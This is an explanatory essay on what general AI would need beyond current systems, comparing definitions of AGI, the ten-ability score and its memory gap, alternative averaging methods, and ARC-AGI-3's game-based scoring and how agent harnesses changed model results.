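# What general AI would need beyond current systems: flexibility, autonomy and reasoning

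## What flexibility, autonomy and reasoning mean for a general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of mental work that people can. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Authors have since set different thresholds for AGI, and some hold that existing systems already qualify. They disagree mostly about how much weight to give three abilities: learning new kinds of work (flexibility), pursuing a goal without help (autonomy) and drawing sound conclusions (reasoning).

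The strongest models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had left open for decades. Any account of what general AI still needs has to start from these abilities, but much of what researchers wrote on the subject, even in early 2026, does not.

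### How a current model is made and used

A current model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so its performance gradually improves. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Good predictions require a lot of stored knowledge. For example, a network that can plausibly continue a chemistry lecture has learned some chemistry. But the resulting model, called a base model, only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

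Later stages of training make the base model useful. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides these stages by what each one teaches. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches form. Preference tuning teaches taste, using scores from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement, using scores from an ordinary program that runs a software test or compares an answer with the correct one.

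This last method has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The model attempts the same problem several times, writing out its steps. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training then makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. Developers need few worked solutions from people because the process, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, finds and reinforces effective patterns of reasoning by itself. The method works only if something can check the answer, which is easy for a sum and hard for a business plan. The model must also succeed at least occasionally, because if every attempt scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Verma devotes a chapter to this common failure.

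Once a developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them. The model can also use its context, which is the text and images it can take into account at one time. It can improve at a task using information in the context, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, three pieces of writing in a company's house style may be enough for it to write a fourth. The improvement is lost when the context is cleared, unless something outside the model has saved it.

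*Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the harness to the rest of the vehicle. By its account, the harness includes a catalogue of tools, a store of notes that lasts between sessions, a component that decides which parts of a long history go back into the context, and often a check on whether the work is done. The core of the harness is a loop, without which the system would stop after one answer. The model writes a request, such as to open a file, and the harness opens it, adds the contents to the context and runs the model again.

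### A new employee's first month

Flexibility is the ability to become competent at new kinds of task from little experience, and to keep that competence. For example, a new employee in an accounts department may have to use an invoicing program she has never seen. She watches a colleague enter a few invoices and makes some mistakes of her own. By the second week she can enter them without help, and she can still do so at the end of the month.

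In the third week, the employee's manager asks her to clear the backlog of unpaid bills and goes on holiday. She decides which customers to chase first, notices that she has written to the wrong one and corrects the mistake, and leaves alone the refunds she has no authority to approve. Autonomy, in this sense, is the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human help, choosing the steps and correcting errors within the limits set. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) also includes the ability to set one's own objectives. The employee did not need that ability to clear the backlog, and it seems a poor test of whether a system can do people's work, because most of that work starts with a request from somebody else.

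Then two ledgers that should agree differ by 270. She recalls that swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, sees that 270 is one, looks for a swapped pair and finds 1,520 typed as 1,250. She is reasoning, which means drawing correct conclusions in several steps, including on problems unlike those met in training. A model that has read thousands of bookkeeping manuals might produce the right answer here from memory, so only an unfamiliar problem shows whether it can reason without them.

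Flexibility, autonomy and reasoning usually occur together in people, so one is fair evidence of the others. Software can have one without the others. A model may reason well enough to find swapped digits in a pair of ledgers within seconds, but start from nothing on a similar pair the next morning because its weights haven't changed. Another may quickly learn to use an invoicing program from examples in its context but need a person to start every step, so it has part of flexibility and no autonomy. An old-fashioned payroll program has some autonomy, since it runs for years without help, but it never learns anything.

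A harness that saves notes makes it harder to say whether an agent has kept a skill. The agent might, for example, write "check for differences divisible by nine" in a file and read the file the next day. Akinrele and colleagues treat memory outside the model as a shortcoming, because the model itself holds no lasting, evolving state. Under most definitions of general AI, only performance counts, so if the agent does the ledgers better in its second week than in its first, the location of the memory is an engineering detail. The performance view is easier to test and is the better guide here. If the critics are right, though, notes will be a poor substitute for skills that are hard to write down, and experiments can check this.

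### Three ways to define the goal

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge ("priors") and practice ("experience") into skill, over a range of tasks it has not met before. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. For example, nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn, which could have been applied to something else. A chess program's skill doesn't imply that it has such an ability.

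Efficiency alone would reward a system for learning trivial things quickly, so Chollet also weighs how far each task departs from the practice for it. He calls this generalisation difficulty and defines it with a measure from theoretical computer science, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, written H:

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution, given training solution) ÷ H(test solution)

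The training solution is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice examples. The test solution is the shortest one that performs well enough on the test. If the training solution also passes the test, nothing needs to be added and the difficulty is zero. If it is almost no help, the difficulty is close to one. No procedure can calculate H in general, so the formula defines the idea exactly but can't be used to compute a score. As a practical test, Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles built on knowledge that people have more or less from birth.

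For Chollet, success would be a system that covers the same range of tasks as people and learns them about as efficiently, starting from similar priors. The tasks have to be new to both the system and its developers, since otherwise the developers may have done the hard part. He regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, with no threshold, and presents his definition as one of several useful ones. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts the definition with a similar reservation. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. A more practical objection is that a customer who wants invoices processed does not care how many examples the system needed. Chollet concedes this for fixed tasks, but his case rests on work that changes in ways nobody planned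 for, as a lot of human work does.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy but doesn't mention learning. A company could meet it in full by spending years and billions of dollars training a system separately for each occupation, yet by Chollet's standard that system might show very little intelligence. Conversely, a system that learned any new game as fast as a child, but worked too slowly or carelessly for anyone to employ, would do well by Chollet's standard and fail OpenAI's. Todd's April 2026 essay, *Do we already have AGI?*, sets the economic threshold at the point where an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

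Defining general AI by its output is attractive because people already measure output. Some definitions use economic effects directly, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a system that generates $100 billion in profits. But law, custom and price all affect what a technology earns, so a capable system could fall short of that threshold for years and a fairly limited one could reach it. OpenAI itself now seems less attached to the idea. Its 2026 statement of principles gives AGI less prominence than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

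*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", rates AI systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold for general AI. It separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of adults who can write English. The paper rates Deep Blue, the chess computer, as an Exceptional narrow system and ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as an Emerging general one.

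Morris and colleagues think their "Competent AGI" level best fits what most people have meant by AGI. A system reaches this level by matching the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. This makes flexibility a requirement, as it is for Chollet, but they don't measure how much practice the learning took. They rate autonomy on a separate scale because people choose how much independence to give a system. The scale runs from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant and collaborator, to an agent that acts alone. A hospital might reasonably supervise a very capable system closely, so a low degree of autonomy in use is weak evidence of low ability.

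The framework's weak point is the word "most", because Morris and colleagues name no set of tasks and do not fix the share a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that how percentiles relate to levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing tests. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the two-way split between narrow and general and propose five degrees of generality instead. In practice, the framework is more useful for ruling systems out, because a critic needs only to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately to show that it is not yet at a level.

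### Absent, or present but unreliable

An AI system that "cannot" do a task may lack the ability altogether, or it may have the ability but succeed only one time in three. Critics often claim the first when their evidence shows only the second. In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) list seven capacities that they say current systems lack, including self-monitoring, restructuring goals and learning after release, and they argue that larger models will not supply them. Their argument is a conceptual comparison between the design of AI systems and the workings of the brain, and they ran no experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, is less absolute. It describes agents that had become more capable and more reliable but still made basic errors.

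Repeated trials are the simplest way to tell the two apart. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's results on the same task can vary widely between runs, especially when the task has many steps, so a single failure shows little. If a system succeeds even once at something luck could not produce, that system has the ability.

Changing the harness, the software around the model, is another way. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives several cases in which the harness changed but the model did not. On 169 programming problems taken from real projects, a package of harness changes raised the number fully solved from 43 to 72. In another case, a model working as a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that did not work. With the same instructions and a fuller harness that used several agents, the same model produced a working game in 6 hours for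 $200. The model had more ability than the simpler harness brought out, although part of the gain may be due to the extra computation.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use, though they admit that crediting the whole system with an ability is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Todd argues, against those who say that only the right harness is missing, that general AI does not exist until someone has built that harness. That seems right as a matter of definition, but an unbuilt harness is a very different obstacle from an undiscovered method of learning when judging how far away general AI is.

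Unreliability also does more damage over long tasks than short ones. If each step of a job succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the agent never catches a mistake, it completes a 20-step job 36 per cent of the time and a 100-step job less than 1 per cent of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, it completes the 100-step job nine times in ten. Someone who looked only at the long job would think the agent had suddenly gained a new ability, when only its error rate had changed. Several confident claims about what AI could not do have probably turned out wrong for this reason. Checking answers also makes an agent more reliable. If it can recognise a correct answer and solves a problem on one independent attempt in ten, it has an 88 per cent chance of solving it within twenty attempts.

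Some evidence suggests that training largely improves reliability. Verma ran many experiments with small models on one or a few graphics processors and concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but does not expand it. His experiments cannot show whether this holds for the largest models, which receive vastly more training. Retries and training that sharpens existing abilities also do not help when an ability is missing, and the clearest candidate for a missing ability is lasting change in the weights after release. An agent can attempt today's ledgers twenty times, but unless it saves a note or a developer trains the model again, it will start from the same place tomorrow.

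## A definition of general AI as ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to be more concrete than Chollet, whose formula nobody can compute, and Google DeepMind, whose levels come with no agreed set of tasks. They define a general AI as one whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, test each one and add up the marks to get a score from 0 to 100 per cent. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI.

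### The theory behind the list

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from about a century of results on mental tests. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, but scores on some tests are more strongly correlated than scores on others. For example, the size of someone's vocabulary predicts how much history they know better than it predicts how well they can rotate a shape in their head. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds clusters of strongly correlated tests and treats each cluster as the sign of an underlying ability.

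The result is a three-level hierarchy. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top and stands for whatever all the tests have in common. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and short-term memory, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without drawing on this research.

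Hendrycks and colleagues work with the middle level. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, trace the ten abilities to a list of sixteen by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also an author of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped smell, touch and bodily coordination, among others, because they aimed to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. They also split long-term memory, a single ability on McGrew's list, into storing new memories and retrieving old ones.

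### The ten abilities and the 2025 scores

Each ability is worth 10 points. The scores below are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags | 4 | 10 |
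| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities using only direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Give the name of a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that will not fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
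| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58 per cent, and some later work uses that figure.

The marks within each ability are more informative than the totals. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction but half for induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern. It got none for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with a card-sorting task where the only feedback is whether each choice was right. It got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm. In retrieval, it got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

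Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar point more critically, arguing that CHC theory fixes the list of abilities but evaluators still choose how to adapt the tests, weight them and treat memory. The treatment of memory affects the score a good deal. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, as McGrew counted them, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57. Jolakoski and colleagues, who combine the scores differently and compare them with a human baseline, put GPT-5 at 54 per cent of that baseline. Leaving out both kinds of memory raised the figure to 72 per cent, while adding vision and hearing, which they normally exclude, changed it by no more than three points.

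The two-digit score is also less precise than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues supply descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can test a system with the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders may reach different totals. A score of 100 means mastering everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and report what share of them the system beats.

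### The zero for memory

GPT-5 could easily recall a shopping list from earlier in a conversation because the list was still in its context. The storage tests check whether it can recall the list later, after that context is gone, and the graders switched off external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another. For example, a very long context can stand in for long-term memory, and a search tool can stand in for accurate recall of facts. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, strain the model's attention and fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They suggest a real solution might be a small added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

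An October 2025 blog post, *a bad definition of agi*, objects that this rule is inconsistent. The graders let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which arguably uses its strength in writing to cover a weakness in logic, but they did not let it keep notes. The post also imagines a mind made of four parts, each stupid by itself, that together think as well as a person. A grader who may disable parts of a system would fail this mind despite its overall ability. The rule does seem inconsistent. The most useful report would give one score with tools and one without, since the difference would show how much the tools contribute.

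Neither kind of score seems to exist for the models of 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and in September Jolakoski and colleagues were still using GPT-5's scores for their frontier model. That month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test, and several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra.

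With tools off, the best models of late 2026 would probably score somewhere between 57 and 90. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, so a 2026 model would probably recover most of the three reasoning points that GPT-5 lost. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and finds that its unevenness no longer comes from simple errors or hallucinations. That is one experienced user's impression, but it suggests that retrieval has improved. There is no similar sign of progress in storage. The consultancy Forrester calls Astra a general AI, but its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concedes that what the model learns "dies with the run". A model that stored nothing would score 90 even with full marks for everything else, which sets the upper end of the range.

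### Averages that hide an absence

A score of 90 for a system that remembers nothing from one day to the next is awkward for the definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit as much. They warn that the total could mislead and recommend publishing all ten marks. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the total itself. His objection is that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces it with the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For *n* abilities with marks s₁ to sₙ:

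M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. Lower values of *p* give the weakest marks more influence. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the marks multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all marks *s*.

Suppose a system scores 90 on four abilities and 1 on a fifth. Its arithmetic mean is 72, its geometric mean 37 and its harmonic mean 5. A second system that scores 60 on all five has a mean of 60 by every method, which is lower than the first system's arithmetic mean but well above its other two means. If the first system's lowest score rises from 1 to 10, its arithmetic mean rises by less than two points, but its harmonic mean rises from 5 to 35.

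Fourati used the version of the scores in which GPT-5 gets 58. Its score drops to 50 when *p* is 0.5, to 16 when *p* is 0, and to 0 when *p* is −0.5 or −1. He averaged the scores over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gave 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

The 16 is not meaningful because it depends on how small a number Fourati substitutes for zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, and a smaller substitute would have given a smaller result. The 24 is less sensitive to this choice, since using a true zero would lower it only to about 22. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of puzzles in the style of Chollet's, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and a model could improve at the puzzles with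 no change in its memory.

His main argument comes from psychology and engineering. Human abilities are correlated, weak working memory can limit reasoning, and a complex machine is often only as good as its worst part. But a correlation between abilities does not show that each one is necessary. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but no one would doubt her general intelligence. Someone who couldn't form new memories, however, would find most jobs far harder. A formula that treats the ten abilities alike can't distinguish these two cases, so it is worth looking at the separate scores.

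Fourati also simulates a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent on storage instead of 0. With the current version of the scores, this raises the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. The stricter averages therefore put GPT-5 much further from general AI, but most of that distance depends on one ability.

### One breakthrough and ordinary engineering

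Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, thinks this ability is the only one that needs a new idea. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances in AI into three sizes. The smallest is business-as-usual research and engineering. The middle size is a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is a "paradigm shift", such as the arrival of pretrained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For each ability on which GPT-5 lost marks, they then ask which size of advance it needs.

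Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary progress to improve most of these abilities. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8 per cent in May 2024 to 70.8 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9. On MindCube, a test of keeping track of one's position in a space, they rose from 38.8 to 59.7 per cent. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 per cent of the questions in one test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often, so the problem looked tractable. In audio, a start-up's voice models were well ahead of those from the largest companies, which suggests that those companies had given it low priority. The least encouraging result was on judging whether filmed events were physically possible, where the best models did little better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary progress to improve that too, but had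 no trend to support this.

Storing new memories is the exception. They call it the most uncertain of the gaps and think it needs a standard breakthrough, perhaps lasting updates to the weights, but probably not a paradigm shift. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that some company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Even with full marks on the other nine abilities, such a model would need more than half marks for memory storage.

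The part about ordinary engineering has held up fairly well, judging by progress in reasoning and reliability in 2026. The part about memory is harder to assess, because calling the missing advance "standard" means guessing the size of a discovery that nobody had made. Reasoning models also had an advantage that may not carry over to memory, since a program could check their answers in mathematics and code. It is much less clear how to check whether a model has kept the right parts of a week's work. Khoja's dates are a personal judgement about when AI will reach a given score on this test, which may not be the same as being able to do what people do.

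### Human tests on machines

Whether the two would coincide depends partly on whether tests designed for people work on software. Psychologists ask people to repeat strings of digits because those who do well at this also tend to do well at other things, such as following a complicated argument, but a computer can store a billion digits without being able to follow an argument.

The same test can measure one ability in a person and another in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott give a good example, though they don't present it as one. Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the person works out which picture completes a pattern. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the testers described the pictures in words, which put them above most people. The picture version had therefore largely measured the models' vision. Khoja and Hiscott take this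 as good news, since better vision would then fix much of the low reasoning score.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between several uses of a test score. Describing how a system did on a test takes little more than careful marking, but predicting how it will do elsewhere requires evidence from outside the test. The paper cites a comparison in which language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not match their rankings by behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Because this result at least partly concerns attitudes, it is weaker evidence against tests of ability. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and raises the possibility that applying CHC theory to language models is a category error.

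That seems too strong, because many of the ten-ability tasks directly test the abilities we care about. If an assistant can't say today what its user told it yesterday, it has a memory problem, and we don't need a theory of human intelligence to see that. The doubt applies to tasks that matter only as signs of something broader, such as sorting cards or repeating digits. Machines may have their own version of the pattern that makes such signs work in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many of the models' abilities rose together as pretraining computation increased. Researchers would still have to check what each of these tasks predicts in machines.

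### One point for planning

Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat. The sample task is the 14-day trip, which a model can plan in a single answer. Nothing on the list requires a system to pursue a goal for a week, notice that its plan has failed and make another. A system could pass every short test and still be too unreliable to finish a long job. The definition covers reasoning well and part of flexibility, through storage and adaptation, but omits almost all of autonomy.

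The omission is deliberate, since Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure mental abilities and say that the score does not directly predict automation. They give separate names to systems that act independently. "Self-Sustaining AI", for example, could operate indefinitely and acquire its own resources, and "Recursive AI" could do all AI research and development without people. Either could arrive before or after general AI.

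Burnell and colleagues come somewhat closer with a rival list of ten. It has separate entries for learning, attention, executive functions (planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking) and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but they would still measure it. They found few good tests for learning, attention, metacognition or social understanding, and they don't think tests of abilities can replace trials of the actual work.

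Todd expected that even 100 per cent on the Hendrycks test would not be enough for general AI, because some important abilities are hard to benchmark. In early 2026, he wrote that AI was still worse than almost anyone at some things, including managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Agents got better at long software tasks during the year, but they relied on notes instead of memory, so they would probably still score close to zero on memory storage when tested without tools.

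## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

Planning accounts for one point out of 100 in the ten-ability test, and nearly all of that test's tasks come with instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the games in March 2026. The best AI models scored below 1 per cent at the time, and in September one of them scored 99.9 per cent.

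### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 is the set of puzzles that Chollet proposed in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that language models improved only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computation.

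The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. By the end of that year, the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in the foundation's 2026 competition, with systems that can run offline.

By early 2026, the foundation suspected that training had spoiled both sets as tests of learning. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, referred to colours by the numbers that ARC files use for them, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Its training data probably included many ARC puzzles. A company can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which leaves the model little to work out during the test.

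### One game, step by step

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move by pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or conventional symbols, such as green for "go". Like Chollet's puzzles, they rely only on core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and can collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

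Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. After the first level, the designers aimed to exclude any level that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The games have codes instead of names so that the names don't reveal the goal. The game cd82 has a container, some paint and a small pattern in the top left corner. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists four abilities that a player needs, and cd82 involves all of them. The player starts by exploring, pressing keys to see what they do. One key turns the container and another applies the paint. Next comes modelling, which means working out a general rule from these observations, in this case that the direction of the container determines where the paint goes. Then the player has to set a goal by guessing, without being told, that the pattern in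 the corner is something to copy. Finally, the player plans a series of key presses to reproduce the pattern, and changes the plan if the result looks wrong.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's tests on 458 members of the public. Of the eleven people who tried the game cd82, eight finished all six levels and two never got past the second.

### How the scoring works

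For each level that a system completes, the foundation compares the number of moves the system made, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (h ÷ a)², where h ÷ a counts as 1.15 at most

If the baseline is 10 moves and the model needs 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the level score is 25 per cent. Testers stop a model once it has made five times as many moves as the baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between moves does not lower the score.

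The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with six levels, a system that matches the human baseline on the first four and then gets stuck scores 10 ÷ 21, or 48 per cent. One that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many moves as the baseline on each scores 25 per cent. The total score is the average over all games.

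Squaring the ratio harshly penalizes trial and error, which the foundation had reason to discourage. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes an early competition in which the winning program made 255,964 moves. The program had learned to predict which clicks would change something on the screen, but otherwise it mostly guessed.

The human baseline has changed once. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level on 14 April 2026 and raised the cap on the ratio from 1 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The second-best player had sometimes made a lucky early choice, and under the old cap one poor level could pull down the score of an otherwise excellent game. The change added about half a percentage point to scores. The models released before April scored below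 1 per cent under both versions, and all the later scores use the median.

This "median player" is better than the median person, because the calculation leaves out everybody who failed to complete the level. The foundation calls its games 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning at least two people finished each one. In its data for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI has estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48 per cent. The pseudonymous critic momom2 complains that the foundation designed its measure to guarantee high scores for people and punish anything below human level. That seems a fair criticism of the launch slogan, which compared 100 per cent for humans with less than 1 per cent for AI. But even 48 per cent was far above the scores of the models of March 2026.

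### What the first scores seemed to show

The best of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. A system could get that score by completing the introductory level in about one game out of ten and nothing else.

In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation argued that reasoning models do well only on subjects that their training covered and whose answers a program can check, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. It thought that machines that could adapt very efficiently and produce fundamental innovations were still well out of reach. When it published the human results in April, it commented, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

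ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of the games and found that models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Pong. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never connected either fact with the pattern in the corner, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for one about sand or flooding. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. That success reinforced the mistake, and Opus never corrected it on the second level, which required the real rule.

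A team at Duke University had already built a harness that let a model run code to search the record of its own moves. In a variant of one game, this raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation reasonably concluded that a harness made for known games does not carry over to new ones, but the 97.1 per cent score also showed that the model could read the grids and could win at least one game once it had a better record of its moves.

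### Why the harness made such a difference

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI investigated in July 2026, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the foundation's standard harness. Reasoning models write private notes before each move, and the harness deleted these after every move. The model could see its past moves and its brief comments on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see about 40 pictures at most, though a game can last hundreds of moves.

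OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises the history when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level with the standard harness.

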